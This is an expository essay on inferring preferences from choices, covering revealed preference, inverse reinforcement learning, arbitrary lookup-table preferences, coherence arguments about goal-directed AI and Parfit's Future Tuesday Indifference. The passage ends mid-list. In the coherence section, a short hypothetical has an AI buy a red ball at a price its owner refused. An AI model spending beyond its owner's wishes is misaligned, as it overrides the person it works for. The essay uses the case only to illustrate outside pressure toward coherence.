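# Arbitrary, History-Dependent and Non-Repeating Preferences, and What Observed Actions Reveal About Them

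## Inferring preferences from observed actions

A preference is an agent's ranking of options. Others cannot observe this ranking directly, so they usually have to infer it from what the agent does, which is called inverse preference inference. Economists have used it since the 1930s to study consumers, and computer scientists took it up around 2000, partly to give machines goals that nobody knows how to write down by hand. Most of the methods assume that preferences are orderly, meaning that the ranking is stable, fairly simple and independent of the agent's earlier choices. But preferences need not be orderly. Someone may want fish on Mondays and lentils on Tuesdays for no further reason, or refuse ever to eat the same dish twice. To see how such preferences affect an observer's conclusions, it helps to start with the methods built for orderly ones.

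People routinely infer others' preferences from their choices without using formal methods. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch containing an eggplant sandwich. If hers was the only box with eggplant, she probably likes eggplant. But if it was also the only box with a cookie, she may just have wanted the cookie.

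### A diner and four dishes

A simpler case than Alice's is a diner who eats at the same restaurant every day and picks exactly one of four dishes, A, B, C or D. An observer writes down each pick and tries to work out what the diner likes.

A diner's choice of dish is an action, and the preference is whatever ranking lies behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* stresses that the two belong to different categories, since preferences are states of mind, and that for machines or institutions one can speak only of preferences reconstructed from choice. Theorists usually ask that a ranking be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two dishes, the diner likes one at least as much as the other. Transitivity means that a diner who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.

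A utility function assigns each dish a number, with higher numbers for dishes the diner ranks higher. If the diner ranks the dishes A, B, C, D from best to worst, the utilities 4, 3, 2, 1 represent that ranking, and so do 400, 3, 2, −7, because only the order of the numbers matters at this stage.

Circumstances are everything that may affect a choice when the diner makes it, such as the date, the menu and how hungry the diner is. The history is the ordered record of what the diner has encountered and chosen so far. For example, "A on Monday, A on Tuesday, B on Wednesday" is a history, and the same three choices in a different order would be a different history.

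### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Economists largely kept mental states in their account of preference but adopted his method of studying it through choices. The method's central condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference: if the diner chooses A from a menu that also contains B, the diner never chooses B from a menu that also contains A. Suppose the diner takes A on Monday, when all four dishes are on offer, and B on Tuesday, when only D has run out. These choices violate the axiom because A was still available on Tuesday.

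The weak axiom is very restrictive. Four dishes make eleven menus with at least two dishes: six pairs, four triples and the full menu. A diner can choose one dish from each menu in 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 ways, but only 24 of these satisfy the axiom, one for each way of ranking the four dishes without ties. This is an instance of a general result, which *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (2023) traces to Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen: choices satisfy the weak axiom if and only if there is a complete and transitive ranking such that the agent always picks what it places highest.

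When the axiom holds, a few choices can reveal the diner's whole ranking. If the diner takes A from the full menu, B from a menu of B, C and D, and C from a menu of C and D, the observer can rank all four dishes and predict the diner's choices from the other eight menus. An observer who sees only choices from the full menu learns which dish ranks first, but not how the others rank.

Choices that satisfy the weak axiom are guaranteed to fit a ranking only if the observer sees enough different menus. For example, an observer who sees only two-dish menus might watch a diner choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No pair of dishes appears on more than one menu, so the choices satisfy the axiom, but they form a cycle, and no ranking fits a cycle. Adding a menu of all three dishes would produce a violation, because whichever dish the diner picks, they rejected it in an earlier choice. *Irrational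 Random Utility Models* (2024) credits Caradonna (2026) with identifying exactly which collections of menus make the weak axiom both necessary and sufficient.

Shoppers face prices instead of menus, so economists apply a relative of the axiom to them, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Suppose soup costs 2 and bread costs 1 on Monday, and the diner spends 6 on three soups. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the diner spends 6 on three loaves. Each day the other day's basket would have cost only 3, so the diner reveals a preference for the soup on Monday and for the bread on Tuesday. The generalized axiom forbids such cycles, of any length, if in at least one step the basket passed over was strictly cheaper than the one bought. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the axiom's consequences. The main result, which Sydney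 Afriat proved in 1967, is that purchases fit some continuous utility function on which more is better if and only if they satisfy the axiom.

A diner who likes A and B equally may take A one day and B the next from the same menu, and the simple form of the weak axiom of revealed preference counts this as inconsistent. The usual fix is to work with the set of all dishes the diner might choose from a menu, which can contain more than one. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Is The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference Falsifiable?* points out that the observer must then watch repeated choices from the same menu over time to fill in the set. Even after a thousand days of A, the diner might take B on the next. Samuelson avoided the problem by claiming only that someone who selects one batch of goods over another "does not at the same time select two over one". But the diner never makes two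 choices at the same time, so the observer adds the comparison across days.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists study this problem for agents whose actions have later consequences. Reinforcement learning trains a machine to collect as much reward as possible, given a rule for how much reward each action earns. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the rule from behaviour. Ng and Russell defined it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

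The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states, each a description of the situation the agent is in
- a set of actions
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after an action
- a reward function $r(s,a)$, which assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later

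"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy specifies what the agent would do in every state. For the diner, "all four dishes on offer" might be one state and "A has sold out" another. Two weeks of full menus would then show the diner's policy for the first state but not for the second.

The value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of behaving as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the menu never changes, so there is a single state, and dishes A, B, C and D give the diner rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, eating A forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Eating B once and then returning to A is worth 2 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, and the same calculation gives 28 for C and 27 for D. The gaps between the values equal the gaps between the rewards because today's dish has no effect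 on tomorrow's situation, so the observer can reason about each meal separately.

To get from behaviour to rewards the observer also needs a link between the two. The simplest link is optimality: the agent always takes an action with the highest value. One pick of B by someone who usually has A then refutes the idea that A is strictly best. Since people slip, and since observers miss things, much of IRL uses the Boltzmann rule instead, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

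$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent chooses the better option. At $\beta = 0$ all options are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the rule approaches optimality. Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the agent in the economic models always chooses the best option, and its choices look random only because it responds to passing influences that the observer cannot see. In Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, the same variation counts as error. An observer who sees only that the diner ordered B therefore cannot tell whether the diner made a mistake or had a reason without an assumption about the planner, meaning whatever turns rewards into behaviour.

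### A worked inference

Suppose the observer starts with three hypotheses about the diner and gives each the same credence. Either A is worth 2 and the other dishes 0, or B is worth 2 and the others 0, or all four are worth 0. Set $\beta = 1$. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^0$ is 1, a diner who likes A picks it with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 3) = 0.711 and picks each other dish with probability 0.096. The probabilities for a diner who likes B are the same with A and B swapped. An indifferent diner picks each dish with probability 0.25.

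The diner orders A, then A again, then B. After each order, the observer applies Bayes's rule by multiplying the credence in each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis assigned to that order, then rescaling the three credences to add up to 100%.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After A | After A, A | After A, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes A | 33.3% | 67.3% | 87.6% | 68.7% |
| Likes B | 33.3% | 9.1% | 1.6% | 9.3% |
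| Indifferent | 33.3% | 23.6% | 10.8% | 22.0% |

The single B lowers the probability of the leading hypothesis by about nineteen percentage points but doesn't rule it out. Averaging over the three hypotheses, the observer should expect A tomorrow with a probability of about 55%.

The order of the meals doesn't affect the final column. B, A, A would also give 68.7%, because the calculation multiplies one probability per meal and the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. So if the diner took B on the third day because they had eaten A on the first two, this observer can't detect it.

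People's judgements seem to follow something like this calculation. Jern and colleagues had participants rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular item, and the predictions of a model built from the Boltzmann rule and Bayes's rule were in line with the rankings. Taking a single candy X over one each of four other candies is strong evidence of liking X, but taking a bag of X and three other candies over a single candy is very weak evidence, since almost anybody would do that.

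### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recall Russell's 1998 observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function.

The most extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. If every dish is worth nothing, all ways of ordering are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that this reward is always a possible solution to the IRL problem. The same problem arises in economics. Dziewulski and colleagues observe that a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles could have made any set of purchases. Economists exclude this case by assuming that more is better, or at least that there is always a slightly better bundle close by. The Boltzmann rule also counts against it, because an indifferent diner would order each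 dish about a quarter of the time, and a long run of A makes this implausible. But excluding the zero reward does not leave a unique answer, and without limits on the form of the reward, any behaviour fits some reward.

Rescaling is a milder problem. Multiplying all of the diner's rewards by ten doesn't change which dish is best, so an optimal diner's choices stay the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that positive scaling preserves the ordering of all policies from best to worst. Under the Boltzmann rule, however, scaling does affect choices. In the example, doubling the value of A from 2 to 4 with $\beta$ fixed at 1 raises the chance of A from 71% to 95%. Halving $\beta$ as well brings it back to 71%. Unless the observer knows $\beta$ from another source, a diner with strong tastes who often makes mistakes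 looks the same as one with mild tastes who rarely does.

Adding a constant to the value of every dish also leaves the choice frequencies unchanged, since the constant cancels in the formula. Rawat and Rust make the general point that choice frequencies determine only the differences between values. If the diner orders A three times as often as B and $\beta = 1$, then A is worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more than B. When there are several states, the constant may vary from state to state. We can assign any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, then change the reward for every move by adding $\gamma\Phi(s')$ for the state the agent enters and subtracting $\Phi(s)$ for the state it leaves. Along any path, the additions cancel against later subtractions, leaving only the term for the starting state, which no policy can change.

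Most of these ambiguities do little harm while the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate show that a reward learned from a Boltzmann-rational agent ranks all policies correctly in the environment where the agent produced the data. This guarantee requires the agent to actually be Boltzmann-rational, and it fails when the reward is used in a new environment.

### What both methods take for granted

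Revealed preference and IRL differ in their mathematics, but in their standard forms they rest on the same three assumptions about the diner.

- There is one stable ranking. Monday's choice and Friday's choice count as evidence about the same thing, so the observer may pool them. The diner's body alone gives some reason for doubt: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that feeding behaviour varies with blood sugar.
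- Past choices have no influence on present ones. The weak axiom compares menus without asking what the diner ate the day before, and a Markov reward function sees only the present state. An observer can write yesterday's dish into the state, but has to suspect beforehand that it matters.
- Circumstances recur, so that choices can be compared. The same dishes have to come up again in a situation that is alike in every respect the diner cares about. A visitor who stays for tea when the alternative is going home, and goes home when the host offers tea or cocaine, breaks the weak axiom on paper, although the second offer plainly changed what staying meant. Dates raise the same difficulty in a purer form. The Institute for New Economic Thinking article quotes a standard economics textbook to the effect that bread today and bread tomorrow are, strictly speaking, distinct commodities. An observer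 who took that literally would never see the diner face the same menu twice, and no sequence of orders could ever break the axiom.

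## Preferences as an arbitrary table of choices

None of the three assumptions behind revealed preference and IRL follows from what a preference is. The usual consistency conditions limit only the form of a ranking. They don't determine which dish ranks above another or require Tuesday's ranking to resemble Monday's.

### What consistency leaves open

On a single day, the four dishes make six pairs. A diner can pick one dish from each pair in 2⁶ = 64 ways, of which 40 contain a cycle such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Transitivity excludes those 40 and leaves the 24 rankings. It doesn't favor any dish, since A, B, C and D each come first in six of the 24. The counts are equal because completeness and transitivity apply in the same way to any two or three dishes, so a ranking that satisfies them still does after A and D trade places.

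The conditions also do not connect one day with another. If the diner has a separate ranking for each day of the week, there are 24⁷ = 4,586,471,424 combinations, all complete and transitive on every day. An observer can add the condition that all seven rankings are the same, which leaves 24 combinations, but that is a claim about this particular diner and may be false.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. The creature is not incoherent, so Grace sees no obvious internal pressure on it to change. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't mind future pain as long as it falls on a Tuesday. The man's preference is much odder, but it doesn't violate transitivity either.

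### Lookup tables

A lookup-table preference is a bare list that assigns a choice, or a whole ranking, to each circumstance, with no rule linking the entries. Formally, it is a function from a set of circumstances to the set of dishes (or of rankings), and any such function will do. In the simplest version the circumstances are the days of the week, and the list gives only the diner's favourite:

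| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | D | A | C | B |

"Arbitrary" here means only that nobody can work out one entry from the others. The diner may follow the table exactly and may be very annoyed to get C on a Monday. Orderly preferences are also tables, such as the table with seven As for a diner who always wants A.

Each of the seven entries can be any of four dishes, so there are 4⁷ = 16,384 tables of favourites. Only four of them have the same dish every day, and more than half (8,400) use all four dishes. Each table of favourites is compatible with 6⁷ = 279,936 combinations of full rankings, since the three dishes below the favourite can come in any order on each day.

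Suppose the observer starts with a uniform prior over the 16,384 tables and knows that the diner always follows the table. The diner orders A, A and B on the first three days, which leaves 4⁴ = 256 possible tables. Each of the four dishes is Thursday's entry in 64 of them, so the observer should still give each dish a 25% chance on Thursday, the same as before the first meal.

A more regular record doesn't help. If the diner orders A every day, the observer's position develops like this:

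| Orders of A so far | Tables that still fit | Chance of A at the next meal | Credence that the table is all A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,384 | 25% | 0.006% |
| 1 | 4,096 | 25% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 256 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 16 | 25% | 6.25% |
| 6 | 4 | 25% | 25% |

The last column rises only because fewer days remain on which the diner could want something else, not because the observer is learning that the diner always wants A. On Sunday morning, after six orders of A in a row, the observer still thinks A, B, C and D are equally likely.

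The result doesn't depend on the length of the week. If the observer has seen n of K entries, 4^(K−n) tables remain, and exactly a quarter of them have any given dish at any given unseen entry. So under a uniform prior over tables, the entries seen never help predict an unseen one, which is a finite case of David Hume's problem of induction. The same is true if the diner makes mistakes. Under the Boltzmann rule, an order of A on Monday leaves some doubt about Monday's entry, but it still isn't evidence about Tuesday's.

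The observer with three hypotheses could expect A with a probability of about 55% after seeing A, A, B because all three hypotheses gave each dish the same value every day. A meal on Monday was therefore evidence about Thursday. An observer who wants to predict has to favour some tables over others before the first meal, for instance because they are simpler.

An observer can fill in a table indexed by weekday after one week, and then predict every order in the following week. The second week also distinguishes a diner with a strange table from one who rolls a four-sided die at every meal. The two look the same in the first week, but in the second the diner with the table repeats all seven orders, while the diner with the die has only a 1 in 16,384 chance of doing so.

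Nothing guarantees that the entries depend only on the weekday, however. They may depend on everything the diner has eaten so far. On Monday there is one possible history, the empty one. On Tuesday there are four, on Wednesday sixteen, and so on:

$$1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1{,}024 + 4{,}096 = 5{,}461$$

A table for one week now needs 5,461 entries, and the number of such tables has 3,288 digits. The observer sees seven of the entries, one per day. A second week doesn't repeat any of them, because every history is longer by then. Even if the diner orders the same seven dishes again, the observer sees seven new entries and isn't checking the old ones.

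### A reward function for any behaviour

Every table of choices, however unruly, maximizes some reward function if the reward may depend on the same circumstances as the table. So an observer can't rely on a failed search for a reward function to show that the choices pursue no goal.

The construction is very simple. Write $\pi(h)$ for what the diner orders after history $h$, and set

$$r(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

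For the weekday table above, the diner earns 1 for ordering the dish listed for that day, such as A on Monday or D on Thursday, and 0 for ordering any other dish. The diner earns 7 in a week, and any other sequence of orders would earn less. So the diner maximizes this reward, and the same construction works for any other table.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that for any policy in any Markov decision process, some reward function makes that policy optimal (Proposition 3). Their reward is 0 for each action that the policy sometimes takes in a given state, and −1 for each action that it never takes there. No policy can earn more than 0 in total, and this policy earns exactly 0, so it is optimal. If it never randomizes, it is also the only policy that is optimal from every state, since any other policy sometimes receives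 −1 in at least one state. But if a diner tosses a coin between A and B, always ordering A or always ordering B would also earn 0, so the coin toss is only one of several optimal policies.

Using rewards of 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 matters when an action can cut the sequence short. Suppose D makes the diner too ill to eat out for the rest of the week, but the diner's table still has D for Monday. With rewards of 1 and 0, ordering D earns 1 and then nothing more. Ordering A on Monday earns 0, but the diner can then follow the table for six more days and earn 6. Ordering A therefore maximizes the total reward, even though the diner orders D. With rewards of 0 and −1, ordering D earns 0 and ordering A earns −1 at best, so the diner's actual order maximizes the total reward.

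Proposition 3 covers policies that depend only on the present state. If the state is simply "four dishes on offer", such a policy is a single dish or fixed odds among the dishes, and the weekday table isn't one of them. If the state also includes the weekday, the proposition covers the table. If it includes the whole history, the proposition covers every history-dependent table too, because each of the 5,461 histories becomes a separate state and the reward is Markov again. Skalse and colleagues credit Jan Leike and colleagues with showing in 2018 that a reward function can make any behaviour optimal when both the policy and the reward may depend on the past. But such a reward function is large, and the one that explains the diner's week of seven meals has 4 × 5,461 = 21,844 values.

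### What a fitted function explains

Critics call a function of this kind a Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the joke about a man who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the holes. They object that it predicts nothing. On Wednesday evening, the observer can put a 1 next to each of the three orders so far, but can't place Thursday's 1 until the diner orders on Thursday. If the observer instead assigns the four dishes utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and assumes that these hold every day, they predict the diner's choice from each of the eleven menus on each of the seven days. That makes 77 predictions, any of which could be wrong.

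Defenders of the construction use it to show that nobody can prove from behaviour alone that a person has no utility function, if the function may depend on anything at all, even the second at which the person sneezes. They don't claim that it helps with prediction. A fitting function always exists, so finding one is not a discovery. The two sides are mostly arguing about different claims, both correct. The essay *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* grants that an extremely complex utility function could in principle model a human's preferences, but points out that infinitely many other kinds of model could too. It recommends asking which model is most useful and which has the fewest assumptions that lead intuition astray.

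The marksman in the barn joke wasn't aiming at anything, but a diner with a genuine lookup-table preference intends every choice. A table drawn up afterward from that diner's choices therefore describes a real preference. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell whether the diner had such a preference or had none.

### Preferences inside the agent

The same construction plays a part in a dispute about advanced AI. Some people had argued that highly capable systems will tend to be goal-directed, meaning that they consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. They relied on coherence arguments, which hold that an agent that doesn't maximize some utility function can end up giving something up and getting nothing in return. The standard example is an agent with circular preferences. Suppose a diner prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap a dish for one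 they prefer. Starting with A, the diner pays 1 to get C, 1 more to get B, and 1 more to get A back. They now have the dish they started with and have spent 3.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the conclusion about goals doesn't follow. Grace reconstructs the reply with a creature that twitches on the ground. The creature maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does in each exact situation and 0 to everything else. So we can't infer anything about how something will behave from the fact that it maximizes a utility function, including whether it will gather resources or pursue distant outcomes.

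The circular diner can use the same defence, because the swaps are a loss only if the diner cares about the dish and the money but not the swapping. Grace compares the diner to someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. They end up where they started with less money, but they haven't been cheated, because they wanted to spend time in Paris.

Grace agrees that any behaviour could be coherent but thinks Shah's argument proves less than people take it to. Coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it can make some behaviours more likely than others. And whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an outsider can find a utility function that fits. Suppose a software assistant signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off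 for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. Some utility function ranks this sequence above all others. But if the assistant wants only a good membership and more money for its owner, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace also imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars stay put for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. This seems right to me about people, and it shows why two agents can behave alike now but differently later.

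To use that difference, an observer needs evidence about what is going on inside the agent. Even then, Grace's argument has little force against a lookup table. Grace expects pressure towards coherence to make an agent less conflicted but otherwise leave it much the same. A creature indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a taste for one exact sequence of trades. Similarly, a diner torn between A and B on Mondays may eventually settle on one. But a diner who wants A on Mondays and D on Thursdays has no conflict to settle, and neither does the creature that values red balls more on Tuesdays.

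Pressure can also come from outside the agent, such as from an AI's owner. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the pair could have done better, and the owner has a reason to alter the AI. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong any of these pressures are, and notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. If the pressures are strong, an observer has grounds for favouring some tables over others, but those grounds come from knowing how the agent came about, not from the record of its choices.

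### Zero and one as utilities

Some critics of the sharpshooter function make a more technical objection, which is that a function with only the values 0 and 1 isn't a utility function in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Their theorem is about lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. It applies to an agent whose ranking of lotteries meets four conditions:

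- Completeness and transitivity, as before.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks lottery P above Q and Q above R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q and some other mixture is worse.
- Independence: if the agent ranks P above Q, this order stays the same when both are mixed with a third lottery in the same proportion.

By the theorem, such an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some assignment of numbers to outcomes. According to the objection, the values of such a function must fill a whole interval, so a function that takes only the values 0 and 1 doesn't qualify.

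We can check this by extending the function to lotteries. The function assigns 1 to every history in which the diner follows the table throughout and 0 to every other history, so the expected utility of a lottery is the probability that the diner follows the table throughout. A lottery with a 30% chance of this has a utility of 0.3. Because the probability can be any number from 0 to 1, the utilities of lotteries fill that interval, even though each history has a utility of either 0 or 1.

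The four conditions hold as well. Any two probabilities can be compared, and the comparisons are transitive. Continuity can be illustrated with lotteries worth 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A 60:40 mix of the best and worst is worth 0.56, which is better than the middle one, and a 40:60 mix is worth 0.44, which is worse. Independence holds because mixing each of two lotteries half and half with a third halves the gap between their values without reversing it. The objection therefore fails, because it mistakes a fact about the values of lotteries for a fact about the values of outcomes.

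A subtler version of the objection relies on lotteries also taking place in the world. Suppose the table has A for Thursday, and the diner tosses a coin to choose between A and B. Tossing the coin already departs from the table, so both resulting histories are worth 0, and so is the toss. Yet the toss looks like an even mixture of A, worth 1, and B, worth 0, which should be worth 0.5. But A after a coin toss and A without one are different histories, so the toss isn't a mixture of the two plain outcomes. This keeps the function consistent, but only by distinguishing outcomes so finely that nothing the diner does with a coin could count against it.

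If the diner cares only about the dish, their choices involving lotteries help reveal their utilities. Suppose the diner orders A on Thursday from the full menu. This choice fits a utility function that gives A 1 and the other dishes 0, but it also fits one that gives A 1, B 0.9, C 0.3 and D 0. The restaurant then offers a choice between B for certain and a coin toss between A and D. The toss is worth 0.5 under both functions, while B is worth 0 under the first and 0.9 under the second. If the diner takes the toss, B isn't worth 0.9 to them.

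### Choices the diner never faces

The diner may never face the choice between B and the toss. This suggests another reply to the claim that everything maximizes some utility function. The claim is empty only if we consider just what the agent actually does. If the observer also knew what the agent would do in other situations, maximizing utility would be a real constraint. Whether this is true depends on which other situations the observer knows about.

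The 0/1 construction fits the diner's whole policy, including the choices the diner would make after histories that don't occur. An observer who learned all 5,461 entries in that policy could predict the diner's week perfectly, but would find nothing that a utility maximizer couldn't do.

Knowing how the diner compares whole policies is more informative, because Proposition 3 concerns only which policy comes first. Skalse and colleagues work through a small environment with two states and two actions, where each action leads to its own state. One can picture two rooms and an agent that goes to the left or the right room at each step. The reward depends on the present room and the move, the discount factor is 0.5, and a coin toss decides the starting room. Four policies involve no randomness: always go left, always go right, stay put, and switch every time. There are 24 ways to rank them without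 ties, and Markov rewards can produce only twelve. The reason is that, whatever the rewards are, the values of the policies satisfy

$$V_{\text{left}} + V_{\text{right}} = 1.5\,V_{\text{stay}} + 0.5\,V_{\text{switch}}$$

so "always left" and "always right" can't both be better than the other two. An agent that ranked them that way would have no Markov reward function on these two states. But it could have one if the state included the history. A reward for leaving the starting room and then staying away for a step would go to "always left" half the time and to "always right" half the time, and never to the other two policies. So this constraint also disappears once the reward may depend on the past.

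Other menus provide a more direct test. Suppose the observer could learn what the diner would pick from each of the eleven menus on this same Thursday, after the same history. Only 24 of the 20,736 possible patterns of choice, or one in 864, fit a strict ranking, so finding that the diner's choices fit one would be a discovery. But this again assumes that A is the same outcome on every menu. Its value may instead depend on what else is on offer, as the value of accepting tea may change for a visitor if the host also offers cocaine. Each combination of menu and dish is then a separate outcome, and a function that gives 1 to the chosen combinations fits all 20,736 patterns. Counterfactual choices therefore provide a test only when combined with an assumption about which differences between situations the diner cares about.

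The observer can also observe only one of these choices directly, because the diner has only one Thursday with this history and sees one menu that day. The observer has to learn the other ten by asking the diner or from other evidence about how the diner decides. Even truthful answers about all eleven menus would reveal only Thursday's ranking. Under a uniform prior over tables of rankings, the observer would still consider each of the 24 rankings equally likely for Friday.

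## Preferences that depend on the time or the circumstances

Many preferences vary according to a condition, which makes them much easier to learn than a table of choices with no rule behind it. Stuart Armstrong's note *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* gives the example of someone who prefers apples during the week and oranges at weekends. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) mentions a customer who chooses cold salad when the weather is warm and hot soup when it is cold. Two rankings and a condition are enough to predict what such a person will choose on any day, but an observer who doesn't know the condition will see choices that keep contradicting each other.

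### Two weeks of contradictions

Suppose the diner eats at the restaurant every day for two weeks. All four dishes are available every day, except that A is sold out on the second Wednesday and B on the second Sunday.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | A | A | A | A | A | B | B |
| Week 2 | A | A | C | A | A | B | D |

The observer records each menu and order but forgets to record the day. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, two meals contradict each other if both dishes were available both times and the diner chose a different one each time. Fourteen meals make 91 pairs, 40 of which are contradictory. For example, the diner chose C over D at one meal and D over C at another.

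The only single ranking that fits all fourteen orders is a four-way tie. A and B must share first place, because the diner took each of them from the full menu. D must be as good as A, because the diner took D when A was available, and C must be as good as B for the same reason. But a four-way tie fits any record of orders, just as a reward of zero everywhere does.

The contradictions disappear when the record includes the day of each meal. There are ten weekday meals and four weekend meals, and the 40 contradictory pairs are exactly those with one of each. The weekday orders fit a ranking with A first and C second, and the weekend orders fit one with B first and D second. Of the 24 × 24 = 576 possible combinations of a weekday ranking and a weekend ranking, only four fit the record.

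### Three explanations of the switch

The observer now knows when the diner switches from A to B, but the switch has at least three possible explanations. The diner may have one stable preference that depends on the day. On any day of the week, they would say that A is best on weekdays and B is best at weekends. Alternatively, the preference itself may change. From Monday to Friday the diner thinks A is best for every day, including Saturday, and from Saturday morning they think B is best for every day, including Monday. Or the diner may have a preference about the circumstances themselves. For instance, they might see a weekend meal as a special occasion and care about when they eat as well as what they eat.

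All three diners order the same dishes at the table, but advance orders can distinguish the first two. If the restaurant takes orders on Wednesday for Saturday, the diner with the stable preference asks for B, while the diner whose preference changes asks for A and regrets it on Saturday.

A diner's orders reveal little about whether the diner cares about the day itself, because the diner isn't choosing the day. Suppose dish A is worth 1 and dish B is worth 0 on weekdays, while A is worth 0 and B is worth 1 at weekends. Adding 5 to the value of every weekend dish makes A worth 5 and B worth 6 at weekends, so the diner still orders B. But a diner with these higher values would give up a lot to move a reservation from Friday to Saturday, whereas the original diner gets a value of 1 on either day and has no reason to move it. To tell them apart, an observer has to see the diner choose between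 days.

Advance orders can also mislead, because people may predict their own tastes badly. Armstrong describes someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but falsely believes they will still want apples. A diner like this may order A for Saturday even though they want whatever they will enjoy at the time. Armstrong considers this a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time instead of at a single moment. In theory a single moment could be enough, because people also have meta-preferences (preferences about their own preferences). One of Armstrong's examples is wanting to be able to follow different tastes at different times.

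The restaurant could test for this meta-preference by letting the diner choose on Wednesday between fixing Saturday's order and leaving it open. A diner who expects to want A on Saturday but still leaves the order open seems to care about what they will want then. A diner who knows that they will want B on Saturday and pays to fix A is trying to overrule their later self. (Armstrong also mentions someone who wants oranges only after a week of apples, but that is a dependence on earlier choices, not on the calendar.)

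### Future Tuesday Indifference

The best-known preference about days is Future Tuesday Indifference, from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit describes a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man cares equally about every other part of his future, and when Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as he does on any other day. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday, even though he knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is just part of a conventional calendar.

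Parfit concludes that the man is irrational, because the fact that a pain will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. Parfit doesn't condemn every preference that lacks a reason. Many people hate the sound of squeaking chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks, which he considers odd but not irrational. He objects to caring less about a pain purely because it falls on one side of an arbitrary line.

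Parfit's other examples include a man who cares half as much about anything more than a year away. He would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now, because at half weight the three weeks count as only one and a half. Parfit allows that it may be defensible to care gradually less about pain as it gets further away, but he finds it hard to believe that pain in 53 weeks could rationally matter only half as much as pain in 52.

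The Tuesday case treats Tuesdays differently from other days and the future differently from the present. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, isolates the difference between days with a character, Garfield, who minds pain on Mondays more than on other days, whether the Monday is past or future. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday than with anaesthetic next Monday. He is also relieved to learn that a childhood accident he had forgotten happened on a Tuesday.

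The main argument against Garfield is that rational preferences ignore differences that give no reason to prefer one thing to another, and that the day of the week is such a difference. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla isn't irrational by this standard, since they like the taste more. But Podgorski shows that the argument conflicts with several popular views:

- Followers of David Hume hold that there are no reasons for basic desires, so Garfield can't lack one that he needs.
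- Some philosophers think that there are reasons for desires but that it is permissible to want something without one.
- If it is good for people to get what they want, then Garfield's desire to avoid pain on Mondays itself gives him a reason to avoid it.

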